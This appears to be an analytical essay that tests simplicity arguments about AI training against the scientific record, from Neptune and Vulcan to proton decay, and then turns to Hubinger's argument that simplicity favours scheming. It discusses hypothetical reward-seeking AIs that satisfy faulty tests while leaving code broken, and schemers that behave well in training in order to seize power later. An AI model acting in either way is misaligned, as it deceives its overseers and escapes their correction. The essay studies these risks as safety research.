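# What the record of simplicity in science implies for simplicity arguments about AI

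## What a simplicity argument about AI says

Scientists have long tended to prefer the simpler of two theories that account for the same facts. This preference, called Occam's razor, has led them to both true and false theories. Researchers who try to forecast AI behavior now use a similar idea to predict what kind of system a training process will produce. A simplicity argument about AI is an argument that one outcome of training is more likely than another because it is simpler.

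The reasoning usually runs as follows. Training favours simple solutions. Solutions A and B would both do well in training, and A is simpler than B. So training is more likely to end in A than in B.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes an argument of this form about goals. One of its subjects is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. A reward-seeking coding system would satisfy a faulty test that it expected to count towards its score, and leave the program broken. The essay treats reward-seeking as a natural result of training partly because the goal is simple, in that one aim covers every task and the system needs no separate habit for each.

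Other simplicity arguments concern scheming, in which a system performs well in training so that it can later gain power for its own goals. Joe Carlsmith sets out one such argument in the report *Scheming AIs*. A great many long-term goals would give a system reason to scheme, and some of them are probably simpler than the goal the developers intended, so a training process that favours simple goals might produce one of them. On the other side, Redwood Research notes that a schemer needs extra machinery, roughly a rule to play along only while doing so serves its long-term goal, and that this machinery might fade if it never does anything in training. So people who expect schemers and people who expect reward-seekers can each claim that their own prediction is the simpler one.

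Another simplicity argument concerns generalization, which is how a trained system behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. A network trained on points that lie roughly along a line will probably place further points on the line too, although infinitely many more complicated curves pass through the same points. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) discusses a recent proposal by Chris Mingard and colleagues that builds on this tendency. They propose that if networks are biased towards simple functions, and the patterns in real data are mostly simple, the match would help explain why networks predict as well as they do.

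### What training leaves open

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Big language models have roughly a trillion of them. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the network's error on samples of data. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever in the network led to the high-scoring actions. If a robot is rewarded for picking up litter, the circuits that made it reach for litter will have more effect on what it does next time.

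Neither method determines on its own what the network will do on inputs outside its training data. For example, a rule that gives a yes/no answer based on three yes/no inputs has eight possible cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the training data give the right answer for five of the cases, 2³ = 8 rules fit the data perfectly, and between them they give every possible combination of answers on the remaining three. More data would help, but realistic problems have far too many cases for data to cover. With thirty yes/no inputs, a million training examples still leave over a billion cases unseen.

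An AI's behaviour in training also leaves its motives uncertain. A coding agent might earn top marks because it seeks only reward, or because good marks get it deployed, where it can pursue some long-term aim. Or training might have given it a patchwork of narrower habits that together produce the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how reinforcement learning shapes what systems pursue, treats all three as able to reach maximum reward in a simplified model of training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, adds that near-identical behaviour in training can go with "radically different outcomes in deployment".

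Every learning method has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Sterkenburg describes this as a basic lesson of machine learning, often summed up as "no free lunch", because the assumptions that make a method succeed in some circumstances make it fail in others.

The probabilistic counterpart of an inductive bias is a prior, a probability distribution over the possible hypotheses before any data come in. One can picture a neural network's prior by setting all the parameters at random many times and counting how often each function appears. A simplicity prior gives more weight to simpler hypotheses or functions. The premise that training favours simple solutions is therefore the claim that the inductive bias of SGD, or of reinforcement learning, behaves like a simplicity prior of some kind. This empirical claim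 is contested. Carlsmith examines Evan Hubinger's argument that simplicity favours scheming, and Hubinger concedes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that researchers do not understand these biases very well.

### What "simple" can mean

The other premise, that A is simpler than B, needs a measure of simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists ten senses of the word in common use, and scientists who agree on the facts can disagree about which theory is simpler. Galileo thought circular orbits were simpler than elliptical ones, while Kepler pointed out that he needed far fewer orbits with ellipses.

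Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), sort many of these senses into two families. Parsimony by components means having few meaningful parts, such as causes, mechanisms or variables. Parsimony by constraints means having little flexibility, so that the model could fit only a few of the patterns the data might show. In their example, the hypothesis that an untested drug does nothing is more parsimonious by constraints than the hypothesis that it has some effect, good or bad and of any size, because the first allows only one outcome and the second allows almost any.

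These two often go together, since an extra adjustable part usually gives a model extra room to fit. But they can rank the same pair of hypotheses in opposite orders. Imagine two models of crop yield:

- Yield depends on rainfall alone, in a straight line, with the starting level and the slope left for the data to fix.
- Yield equals exactly twice the rainfall plus three times the sunshine plus the fertilizer, in some fixed units.

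The rainfall model is simpler if we count components, because it has one variable rather than three, but less simple if we measure flexibility. It can fit any two fields that had different rainfall, whatever they yielded, whereas a single field could refute the three-variable model. Quantum electrodynamics, which Dubova and colleagues mention, is a larger example from physics. It posits many theoretical components and makes extremely precise predictions.

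For trained networks, two further measures matter more. The first is how long the code would be if what the network does were rewritten as ordinary computer code. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity" and attributes it to Hubinger. The second, parameter simplicity, is how few of a network's parameters are needed to carry out an algorithm. Carlsmith mostly prefers this measure because SGD has to divide a network's parameters among different jobs, so a network that does one job with fewer parameters has more left for other jobs that also earn reward. However, how to count the parameters an algorithm needs is an unsolved problem. The two measures probably correlate, but they can differ. For example, a few lines of code can run a loop a million times, while a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers has no such loop and might need a great many parameters to reach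 the same answers.

A simplicity argument also depends on whether one measures the goal or the whole system. *The behavioral selection model* warns that talk of simplicity priors usually refers to the goal alone and leaves out the machinery that turns the goal into behaviour. A schemer could have a very simple goal and still be the more complicated system.

Finally, "simple" sometimes just means "probable beforehand". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity and illustrates it with a murder in a town of a thousand equally likely suspects. "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because about half the suspects fit the first description and only a few fit the second. Someone who calls scheming simple in this sense is making a counting argument, which says that scheming is likely because more of the possible results of training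 involve it. Whether or not that argument is good, it doesn't rely on a bias towards simplicity.

The trivial sense of simplicity is easily confused with the others, as an old dispute shows. The statistician Harold Jeffreys held that simpler laws are more probable before any data are seen, so he ranked straight lines, y = a + bx, above parabolas, y = a + bx + cx². The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* article recounts the philosopher Karl Popper's objection that every straight line is also a member of the parabola family, with c = 0. "The law is a line" therefore cannot be more probable than "the law is in the parabola family". Yet three data points can be enough to refute the line, while refuting the parabola takes at least four. The line is thus simpler by constraints, but the parabola family is simpler in the trivial sense. Jeffreys's ranking becomes possible if c is required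 to be nonzero, but the rules of probability then allow the opposite ranking too, so either one needs a further argument.

### Program length and the choice of language

When theorists want an exact definition they usually turn to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, relative to a chosen programming language. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it as

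$$C_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here x is a string of symbols, |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and U is a universal machine, which can run any program and so serves as the language. Bédard's example is the first ten billion decimal digits of π. Sending them digit by digit takes about forty billion bits, and counting how often each digit occurs doesn't reveal a pattern that would shorten the message much. But a program that computes π from a formula and stops after ten billion digits is only a few lines long.

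No program can compute this quantity for every string. If one could, we could use it to write a program that searches for the first string whose complexity exceeds some huge number B. That search program would be only a little longer than B written out, so it would describe the string in far fewer than B bits, contradicting the string's complexity being greater than B. Researchers who measure the complexity of what networks learn therefore use stand-ins, such as the string's size after compression by a standard algorithm.

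A more serious difficulty for forecasts is that the length of a description depends on the language. A circle has the equation r = a in polar coordinates and x² + y² = a² in Cartesian ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a harder example. Call a thing grue if someone first observes it before some future time t and it is green, or first observes it after t and it is blue. Call it bleen if the colours are the other way round. In English, "all emeralds are green" is short, while saying that they are all grue takes a clause about time. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", saying that they are all green takes the clause instead. Goodman was writing about induction, but his two hypotheses resemble a pair that worries AI forecasters, namely that a system will behave well throughout, or that it will behave well only until some condition changes.

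The invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, apart from some deliberately wasteful ones, there is a constant b such that

$$|C_U(x) - C_V(x)| \le b \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The proof starts with the shortest Python program for x. Putting a Python interpreter written in another language, LISP, in front of it gives a LISP program for x that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument with the languages swapped gives the other half of the bound. Bédard adds that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

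When descriptions are short, the choice of language can decide which hypothesis counts as simpler. Suppose A takes 40 bits in one language, B takes 60, and the constant between that language and another is 300 bits. In the other language A may take as many as 340 bits, and B may take fewer. The theorem guarantees that A remains shorter than B only if the gap between them is more than twice the constant, because changing the language can lengthen A by up to the constant and shorten B by as much. Here the gap would have to exceed 600 bits, and it is only 20. A gap of 100,000 bits would easily be large enough. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, the 20-bit gap makes A about a million times likelier than B, and a different language could reverse those odds.

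People who work with short strings know this problem. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) warns that different machines can give short strings different values "or even different orders", and *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on measuring the complexity of short sequences, notes that for any given sequence some machine makes its complexity minimal. Sterkenburg writes that if we fix the sequence first and choose the two machines afterwards, the difference between its two complexities "can be literally anything".

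Ruling out such perverse machines makes the problem smaller, but may not remove it for AI. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Kolmogorov supposed reasonable choices would give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of that size matters less for a genome or a long text than for an AI's goals. Carlsmith roughly calculates that, if a system has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, specifying an average one takes at most about 50 more bits than specifying the simplest. Carlsmith does not compare this number with Kolmogorov's, and counts it in parameters at one bit each, so the comparison is loose. Still, if the differences between candidate goals are anywhere near that size, the choice between two reasonable languages could outweigh them. Carlsmith says it is unclear when such constants matter to the argument about scheming.

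Sterkenburg says that arguments for treating a particular language as the natural one look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, which was the point in question. Parameter simplicity partly avoids this problem because the network's own design takes the place of the language. But any simplicity ranking then depends on facts about that design, which have to be established.

### Two questions under one name

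In science, Occam's razor is mostly about whether the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well is more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from a methodological version, which says it is sensible to adopt the simpler theory as a working theory. A scientist might do that just because the simpler theory is easier to use.

A forecaster of AI is asking whether a given training process, run on given data, produces the simpler of two systems. This question is about how training works, not whether the world is simple. SGD could favour simple functions in a world full of complicated truths, in which case networks would often be wrong, or it could favour complicated functions in a simple world.

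Whether simpler theories tend to be true does bear on what training produces when a network is learning facts about the world. If the patterns behind the data are simple and training favours simple functions, the network will tend to predict new cases correctly, and Carlsmith suggests that this may be part of why SGD works as well as it does. The same reasoning doesn't apply to goals because, as Carlsmith notes, unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a preference for simplicity to help find. SGD might favour simple goals anyway, much as a person can like a simple moral code without believing that any code is correct, but the success of simple theories in physics would be little reason to expect this. The history of science is evidence about when simpler theories turn out to be true, and applying it to what training produces requires a further inference that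 few of the people who argue about AI have spelled out.

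## Where simpler theories won and lost in science

Some ideas that scientists have favoured for their simplicity also implied a measurable number. Such ideas were right about the orbit of Uranus, partly right about atomic weights, and wrong about the orbit of Mercury, the genetic code and proton decay, although in some cases the verdict depends on what one means by simple.

### Unseen planets

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and over the following decades it drifted away from the path that Newton's law of gravitation predicted. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) quotes a list of possible explanations by the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. The list includes resistance from the ether (a thin medium that physicists then thought filled space), a large satellite of Uranus, an unknown planet, and a law of gravitation that is less accurate far from the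 Sun.

Le Verrier chose the unknown planet, a simple explanation in the sense that one body, obeying the same law as every other, would account for all the errors. A passage in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) shows that he considered changing the law a last resort, permissible only once every other cause had failed. But a changed law could seem simpler to someone who counts objects, because it needs no new planet, so even here the ranking depends on the kind of simplicity one means.

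Le Verrier used the errors in Uranus's predicted orbit to calculate where an unseen planet had to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched there with a telescope in Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in England, but his prediction was off by about ten degrees.

Another simple idea in the calculation failed. Le Verrier started from Bode's law, a rule of thumb that estimates the planets' distances from the Sun by repeated doubling. It had worked well out to Uranus, but it put the next planet at about 39 times the Earth's distance, and Neptune is at about 30. The predicted direction was still good, mainly because a heavier planet further out would have pulled on Uranus in much the same way over the relevant years.

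Mercury posed a similar problem. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves round. Berche and Medina list its advance as 5,599.7 arcseconds a century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.6 of these and the pull of the other planets for about 531.5, which leaves 42.6 unexplained, with an uncertainty of 0.9. According to Ni's *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (2005), Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 in 1859, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised it to 43 in 1882 with better data.

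Le Verrier explained this gap as before, by proposing a planet inside Mercury's orbit or, according to *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016), at least a belt of smaller bodies. A French country doctor reported seeing such a planet cross the face of the Sun in 1859, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. According to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), he admitted that the object was too light to shift Mercury's orbit by the required amount but kept believing in it. Vulcan does not exist, and it failed to appear when astronomers predicted it would. Asaph Hall also objected, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), that bodies so close to the Sun would disturb the motions of other planets.

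If anything, the argument for Vulcan should have looked stronger than the argument for Neptune, because the same method had already led to Neptune's discovery. An astronomer in 1859 who considered only which explanation was simplest could not have known that the method would fail this time.

Astronomers made the same argument a third time when Uranus and Neptune seemed to stray slightly from their predicted paths. Percival Lowell proposed another planet, and Clyde Tombaugh's discovery of Pluto in 1930 seemed to confirm it. But in 1978 astronomers discovered Pluto's moon, which let them work out that Pluto's mass was far too small to have had the effect. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*, a cosmology paper that compares the three episodes, attributes this last anomaly to inaccurate data. So an unseen planet explained one of the anomalies, a flaw in Newton's theory explained Mercury's, and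 measurement error explained the third.

### A small change to the law of gravity

With Vulcan in doubt, Hall turned to Le Verrier's last resort. He supposed that gravity weakens very slightly faster than the square of the distance, so that the force is proportional to 1/r^(2+δ) for some tiny δ. For a nearly circular orbit, a formula by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand then gives the angle that the planet travels between one perihelion and the next:

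$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} \approx 2\pi + \pi\delta$$

If δ is zero, the planet returns to its perihelion after exactly one turn. If δ is 0.00000016, the perihelion advances by about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the advance adds up to about 43 arcseconds a century.

The repair is very small. It adds no new bodies and changes only the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, in the seventh decimal place. *Celestial Mechanics*, an 1896 review of Newcomb's work on the planets, reports that he thought it the only probable explanation and used it in his astronomical tables, with an exponent of 2.0000001612.

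Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, is much more elaborate. In place of a single force law it has ten linked equations that relate the curvature of space and time to matter and energy. For a planet, they imply that the perihelion advances in each orbit by

$$\varepsilon = \frac{24\pi^3 a^2}{T^2 c^2 (1-e^2)}$$

where a is half the long axis of the orbit, T is the time the planet takes to go round, e measures how elongated the orbit is, and c is the speed of light. Astronomers and physicists already knew all of these quantities, so Einstein had no number left to adjust. His calculation, which *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021) reproduces, gave 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury, against an observed 45 ± 5.

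The predictions of Hall's law and Einstein's theory agree for Mercury but differ for the other planets. Under Hall's law, every planet's perihelion advances by the same angle per orbit, while under Einstein's theory the angle is smaller for planets farther from the Sun. The figures below are in arcseconds per century.

| Planet | Hall's law, with Newcomb's exponent | General relativity | Unexplained advance that Einstein cited |
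|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.37 | 43 | 45 ± 5 |
| Earth | 10.45 | 4 | 11 |
| Mars | 5.55 | 1 | 9 |

On these numbers alone, Hall's law did better. Einstein gave little weight to the figures for the Earth and Mars because the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit is hard to locate, and the errors he listed, roughly 4 arcseconds either way for Mars, support that judgment. Later measurements settled the question in relativity's favor. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* reports that radar has measured Mercury's excess advance to within about 0.1 percent, and *Des premiers travaux* says that general relativity now matches the perihelia of the planets to within a few parts in 100,000. For Venus, Hall's law gives 17 arcseconds a century, about twice what relativity gives.

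Accounts differ on what counted against Hall's law before that. Berche and Medina write that the new exponent spoiled the results for the other planets. But according to the 1896 review, Newcomb found that its effects on them fell within the possible errors of observation, and the review treated the Moon's orbit as the deciding test. Hall's law predicts that the Moon's orbit turns by about 1.4 extra arcseconds a year. The best theory of the Moon at the time left 1.56 arcseconds a year unexplained, so the law seemed about to succeed a second time. Better calculations in the following years removed that discrepancy without Hall's law, and *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* gives the conflict with the Moon's orbit as the reason the proposal fails.

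It isn't clear that this case counts as a defeat for simplicity. Dubova and colleagues distinguish having few components from having little flexibility, and Einstein's theory has more components than Hall's law but less flexibility on this question. Hall could have chosen an exponent to fit almost any advance of Mercury's perihelion, while general relativity allowed only one value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widespread claim that simplicity played a key role in the development and early acceptance of Einstein's theories. Someone who accepts that claim could count this case as a win.

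### Whole-number atomic weights

In 1815 the English physician William Prout pointed out that the atomic weights chemists had measured were close to whole numbers if hydrogen counted as 1. He then suggested that hydrogen might be the material that all the other elements formed from. If so, one kind of matter would replace dozens, and every atomic weight would be a whole number.

Better measurements contradicted Prout's hypothesis. Chlorine's atomic weight was about 35.5, and improved techniques did not bring it closer to 35 or 36. Some chemists proposed that the basic unit was half a hydrogen atom, and later a quarter. This saved the hypothesis but made it much easier to satisfy, since every number is within an eighth of a multiple of a quarter. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had initially believed Prout, carefully measured several elements and concluded in 1860 that the hypothesis was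 an illusion.

But too many of the atomic weights were close to whole numbers for chance to be a likely explanation. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt estimated that the probability of such a close match by chance was at most one in a thousand.

Isotopes explained both the pattern and the exceptions. Atoms of a single element can differ in mass while behaving almost identically in chemical reactions, so chemists had been weighing mixtures without knowing it. Francis Aston separated them around 1920 with an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. He found that chlorine contains atoms of mass close to 35 and others of mass close to 37. Roughly 76 percent are of the lighter kind, so the average is

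$$0.76 \times 35 + 0.24 \times 37 \approx 35.5$$

The idea that all atoms are built from hydrogen was still only partly right, because nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons. The masses of single isotopes are also not exact multiples of hydrogen's. Four hydrogen atoms together weigh 4.031 on the modern scale, while a helium atom weighs 4.003, because some mass leaves as energy when the particles bind.

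Stas was right to reject the hypothesis as Prout had stated it. A similar hypothesis, that every nucleus consists of a whole number of particles with nearly equal masses, is true. But the evidence for it depended on the fact that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, which no chemist of 1860 could have discovered by asking which theory was simpler.

### A genetic code with exactly twenty words

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Cells build proteins according to sequences of four chemical letters, which in RNA are A, C, G and U. By the mid-1950s many biologists suspected that three letters specify one amino acid. But four letters make 4³ = 64 triplets, far more than twenty, and nothing visible marked where one triplet ends and the next begins.

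In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed a code that would solve both problems. Only some triplets would be words, chosen so that reading a message from the wrong starting point never produced a word. They called this a code without commas.

Such a code can have at most 20 words. AAA cannot be a word, because two copies in a row, AAAAAA, also contain AAA starting from the second letter. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets. These fall into 20 groups of three rotations, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. A code can use only one triplet from each group, because ACGACG, for example, also contains CGA and GAC, starting from the second and third letters.

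One code with all 20 consists of every triplet whose middle letter comes later in the alphabet than its first letter and no earlier than its third. There are 2 such triplets with C in the middle, 6 with G and 12 with U. Reading one letter late gives the last two letters of one code triplet and the first letter of the next. This breaks the rule because the middle letter never comes later in the alphabet than the first. Reading two letters late gives the last letter of one code triplet and the first two letters of the next. This also breaks the rule, because the middle letter always comes earlier than the third.

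So an elegant assumption gave exactly the number biologists wanted to explain, with nothing to adjust. But Crick, Griffith and Orgel warned in their paper that their reasoning was too precarious to inspire much confidence on theoretical grounds alone.

In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made only of the letter U to an extract of bacteria. The extract produced a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. UUU was therefore a word, which is impossible in a code without commas. By 1966 biologists had worked out the whole table. Of the 64 triplets, 61 specify amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. Some amino acids have six triplets and others have one. The cell keeps its place by starting at a particular point and reading three letters at a time.

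The match with the twenty amino acids was a coincidence. There had been some warning that such coincidences could easily happen, because the physicist George Gamow had obtained the same number in 1954 from a different scheme, which was also wrong. Crick later wrote that Occam's razor is useful in physics but "can be a very dangerous implement in biology" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

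### One force and the decay of the proton

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, includes the strong force, the weak force and electromagnetism, each with its own strength. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that all three are aspects of a single force. Their theory is named after SU(5), the smallest mathematical symmetry of the right type that can contain the symmetries of the three forces. The Standard Model sorts the 15 matter states in each family of particles into five sets, while SU(5) needs only two. The theory also explains why the proton's electric charge exactly balances the electron's, which the Standard Model's symmetries alone do not require.

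Physicists had reason to take this kind of argument seriously. An earlier theory that brought electromagnetism and the weak force into one framework had predicted two new kinds of particle, the W and the Z, and in 1983 experimenters at CERN found both close to the predicted masses.

If SU(5) is right, a proton can occasionally turn into lighter particles, such as a positron and a pion. In the minimal version of the theory, estimates of the proton's average lifetime ran from about 10²⁸ to a few times 10³¹ years. Physicists can test this without waiting that long by watching many protons at once. A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3 × 10³² protons, so if their average lifetime were 10³⁰ years, about 300 would decay each year.

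A detector holding several thousand tonnes of water in a salt mine in Ohio found no such decays. By 1983 its results implied that the proton's lifetime for decay into a positron and a pion is at least about 6 × 10³¹ years, longer than minimal SU(5) allows. In 2020 the much larger Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan raised this lower limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. Minimal SU(5) also predicts a value of about 0.21 for a quantity that describes how electromagnetism and the weak force mix. Early measurements agreed, but more precise ones give 0.231.

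These results refute only the simplest version. Theories with more particles or a larger symmetry can predict a longer-lived proton, and some of them remain possible. Physicists still don't know whether the three forces are really one.

### When simplicity helps a model predict

Much of science consists of building models for prediction, with no expectation of finding a fundamental law. Here the case for simplicity usually rests on noise. A flexible model can fit the accidental features of the data it was built on, and these will not recur in new data. Statisticians split a model's average squared error on new cases as follows:

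$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the systematic error that remains when a model is too rigid, or otherwise wrong, to capture the real pattern. Variance is the error that arises because the fitted model changes from sample to sample. Making a model more flexible usually reduces its bias and, at least at first, increases its variance, so the best model lies between the most rigid and the most flexible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions cases from crop science in which relatively simple models improved accuracy and let researchers do more with less data. Reasoning from this trade-off, many researchers expected very large neural networks to predict badly, but they were wrong.

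Dubova and colleagues argue that the value of simplicity depends on whether the assumptions behind it are true. Simplifying a model requires assuming, for example, that most variables don't matter or that a relationship is a straight line. If the assumption is right, the model needs less data and is less affected by noise. For instance, if most untested drugs do nothing, starting from "no effect" will give good predictions on average. They also report little evidence that complex models are better than simple models based on a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes or how disadvantaged families will fare.

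If the assumption is wrong, collecting more data with the same model won't fix it, and the model can show patterns that aren't there. In one of their examples, simple models of brain activity show regular oscillations when the activity is only drifting slowly across space and time. In another, the estimated relationship between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age on its box can be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes facts such as the number and weight of the pieces.

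A wrong model can also lead researchers to do the wrong experiments. Dubova and colleagues describe a computer simulation in which artificial scientists either used their current theories to design experiments or chose experiments at random. The theories had the wrong structure, as deliberately simplified theories often do, and random choice led to better models in every setting tried. But real scientists who ignored everything they knew would probably waste a lot of money.

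Recent successes of complex models are more direct evidence. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind with tens of millions of adjustable parameters, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) reports that climate forecasts improve when researchers combine dozens of models from different laboratories, even though some of them contradict one another.

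Both successes show that a very complicated model can predict well, but not that the complexity helped. AlphaFold's closest rivals were complicated too, and its designers built in a good deal of knowledge about evolution and geometry, a kind of constraint that Dubova and colleagues say can help. Averaging several climate models can cancel some of their separate errors, but this would also work with simple models.

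A complex model can also be a step toward a simpler theory. Dubova and colleagues describe psychologists who fitted a complex machine learning model to about 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment, then used it to find what their simpler theories of moral judgment were missing. In other fields, researchers have compressed a trained complex model into a small one that is just as accurate. When they trained the small model directly on the data, it was less accurate.

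### What famous cases can support

A forecaster can't use these cases to estimate how often the simpler of two hypotheses is right, because they are famous, and cases often become famous for their dramatic endings. It would be just as easy to choose cases more favorable to simplicity. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument that a preference for fewer entities helped lead to the discovery of the neutrino and to Avogadro's hypothesis about the number of molecules in a gas, both of which held up.

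Collecting every successful theory would not be enough either. According to the encyclopedia, most theories with some kind of simplicity might have failed even if all the successful ones had it. To find out, one would need to count the failures, but nobody has a list of the ideas that scientists tried briefly and never published. The problems scientists have solved so far may also be unusually easy, with simpler answers than the remaining problems have.

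It is also hard to decide which cases to count. Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the Sun is a standard example of simplicity leading to the truth, but some historians see no clear sense in which it was simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. Someone who already knows which theory won can usually find a measure by which the winner was simpler, both in this case and in that of general relativity.

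In *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, McAllister (1996) tries to explain why scientists may trust simplicity more than the record warrants. He suggests that scientists come to find a feature of theories attractive, including a particular form of simplicity, when theories with that feature have succeeded. If some form of simplicity is linked to success, scientists should eventually find it this way. McAllister argues that the evidence doesn't show they have already found such a link between beauty and truth, though Einstein and many other twentieth-century scientists thought they had.

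The cases better support a more limited claim, that an appeal to simplicity cannot by itself show which arguments will succeed. Le Verrier made the same argument about Uranus and Mercury, using the same law and much the same mathematics, but was right only about Uranus. Physicists who hoped to unify the forces were right about the W and Z particles but wrong about proton decay, at least in the simplest version of the theory. In each pair, the arguments appealed to simplicity in much the same way, and the outcomes differed because of facts about the solar system and about particles. The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that whenever an appeal to simplicity succeeds, it does so because of facts of this kind.

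None of these writers applies this history to forecasts of what AI training will produce. If it does apply, a forecaster cannot cite the discovery of Neptune to support the argument that training will produce schemers because scheming is simple. The forecaster would need evidence about the training process itself.

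## The view that simplicity favours scheming

Some AI safety researchers argue that the preference for short explanations that served physicists well also operates in SGD, and that this preference will favour scheming once AI systems understand how people are training them. Evan Hubinger gives the most detailed version in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a 2022 talk, where he calls scheming "deceptive alignment".

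### Short laws and short programs

The view starts from a reading of the history of science that favours simplicity. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and it led astronomers to Neptune. A complete table of the known planets' past positions would have matched the old observations at least as well, but would not have led anyone to a new planet. On this reading, Vulcan can count as a setback rather than a counterexample, because the theory that explained Mercury's orbit was also a short set of equations.

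In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a general method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction. The method is to take every program that could have produced the data so far and give each one the weight

$$2^{-K}$$

where K is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. The programs then vote on what comes next, in proportion to their weights.

This works well whenever a short program generates the data. Suppose a 100-bit program generates a sequence of yes/no answers, and we always predict the answer whose programs have more total weight. Each time we are wrong, we eliminate the programs that predicted the wrong answer, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight is at most 1 at the start (in languages where no program is the beginning of another), and it can't fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the weight of the true program, because that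 program is never eliminated. We can therefore make at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

Like Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff's method is uncomputable and depends on the choice of programming language. Carlsmith points out that any probability distribution over infinitely many programs must favour shorter ones in the long run, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Solomonoff's prior specifies the rate, halving a program's probability with each additional bit.

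Hubinger believes that short rules predict best. As he puts it in the talk, "real world data is simplicity-distributed". Developers want networks that handle new cases well, so he expects them to keep moving towards training methods that find short algorithms. If he is right, the success of simple theories in science is relevant to AI training because it affects which methods developers choose.

Hubinger's evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained language models of different sizes to translate. The smallest models that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new sentences, and larger ones did better. He takes this to mean that methods that favour fast computation predict badly, while a larger network can use a simpler algorithm that takes longer to run. But this depends on treating a small network as a fast one. Someone who treated it as a simple one would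 conclude from the same results that methods that favour simplicity predict badly.

The argument also has to apply to goals as well as beliefs, but Carlsmith notes that there are no true goals for a preference for simplicity to help us find. The argument can extend to goals only if a training process that favours short algorithms does so throughout the network, including the part that holds the goal.

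### Three systems that behave alike

Suppose developers train an AI on tasks so varied and difficult that it can do well only if it fully understands what they want. If it learns to run to the right-hand edge of a video game because the gold coin is always there, they move the coin. Hubinger assumes that they continue until no such mistakes remain. Every system that training could still produce then behaves perfectly in training, so which one it produces depends on the inductive bias.

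Hubinger compares three such systems, using Buck Shlegeris's analogy of a God who wants people to follow the Bible:

- A system with a built-in goal has parameters that spell out what the developers want. It resembles Jesus, who follows the Bible because he wants exactly what God wants.
- A system with a pointer has a goal like "do whatever my developers want", and has to find out what that is. It resembles Martin Luther, who studied the Bible in order to obey it.
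- A schemer has some other long-term goal, and satisfies the developers because they might otherwise change it. It resembles Blaise Pascal, who in this analogy follows the Bible only to stay out of hell.

He then splits the length of each system's algorithm into three parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{world model}} + C_{\text{optimizer}} + C_{\text{goal}}$$

The world model is what the system knows about the world, and the optimizer is the part that works out how to reach a goal. All three systems need both. Hubinger assumes these parts are about equally long in each system, which leaves only the goals to compare.

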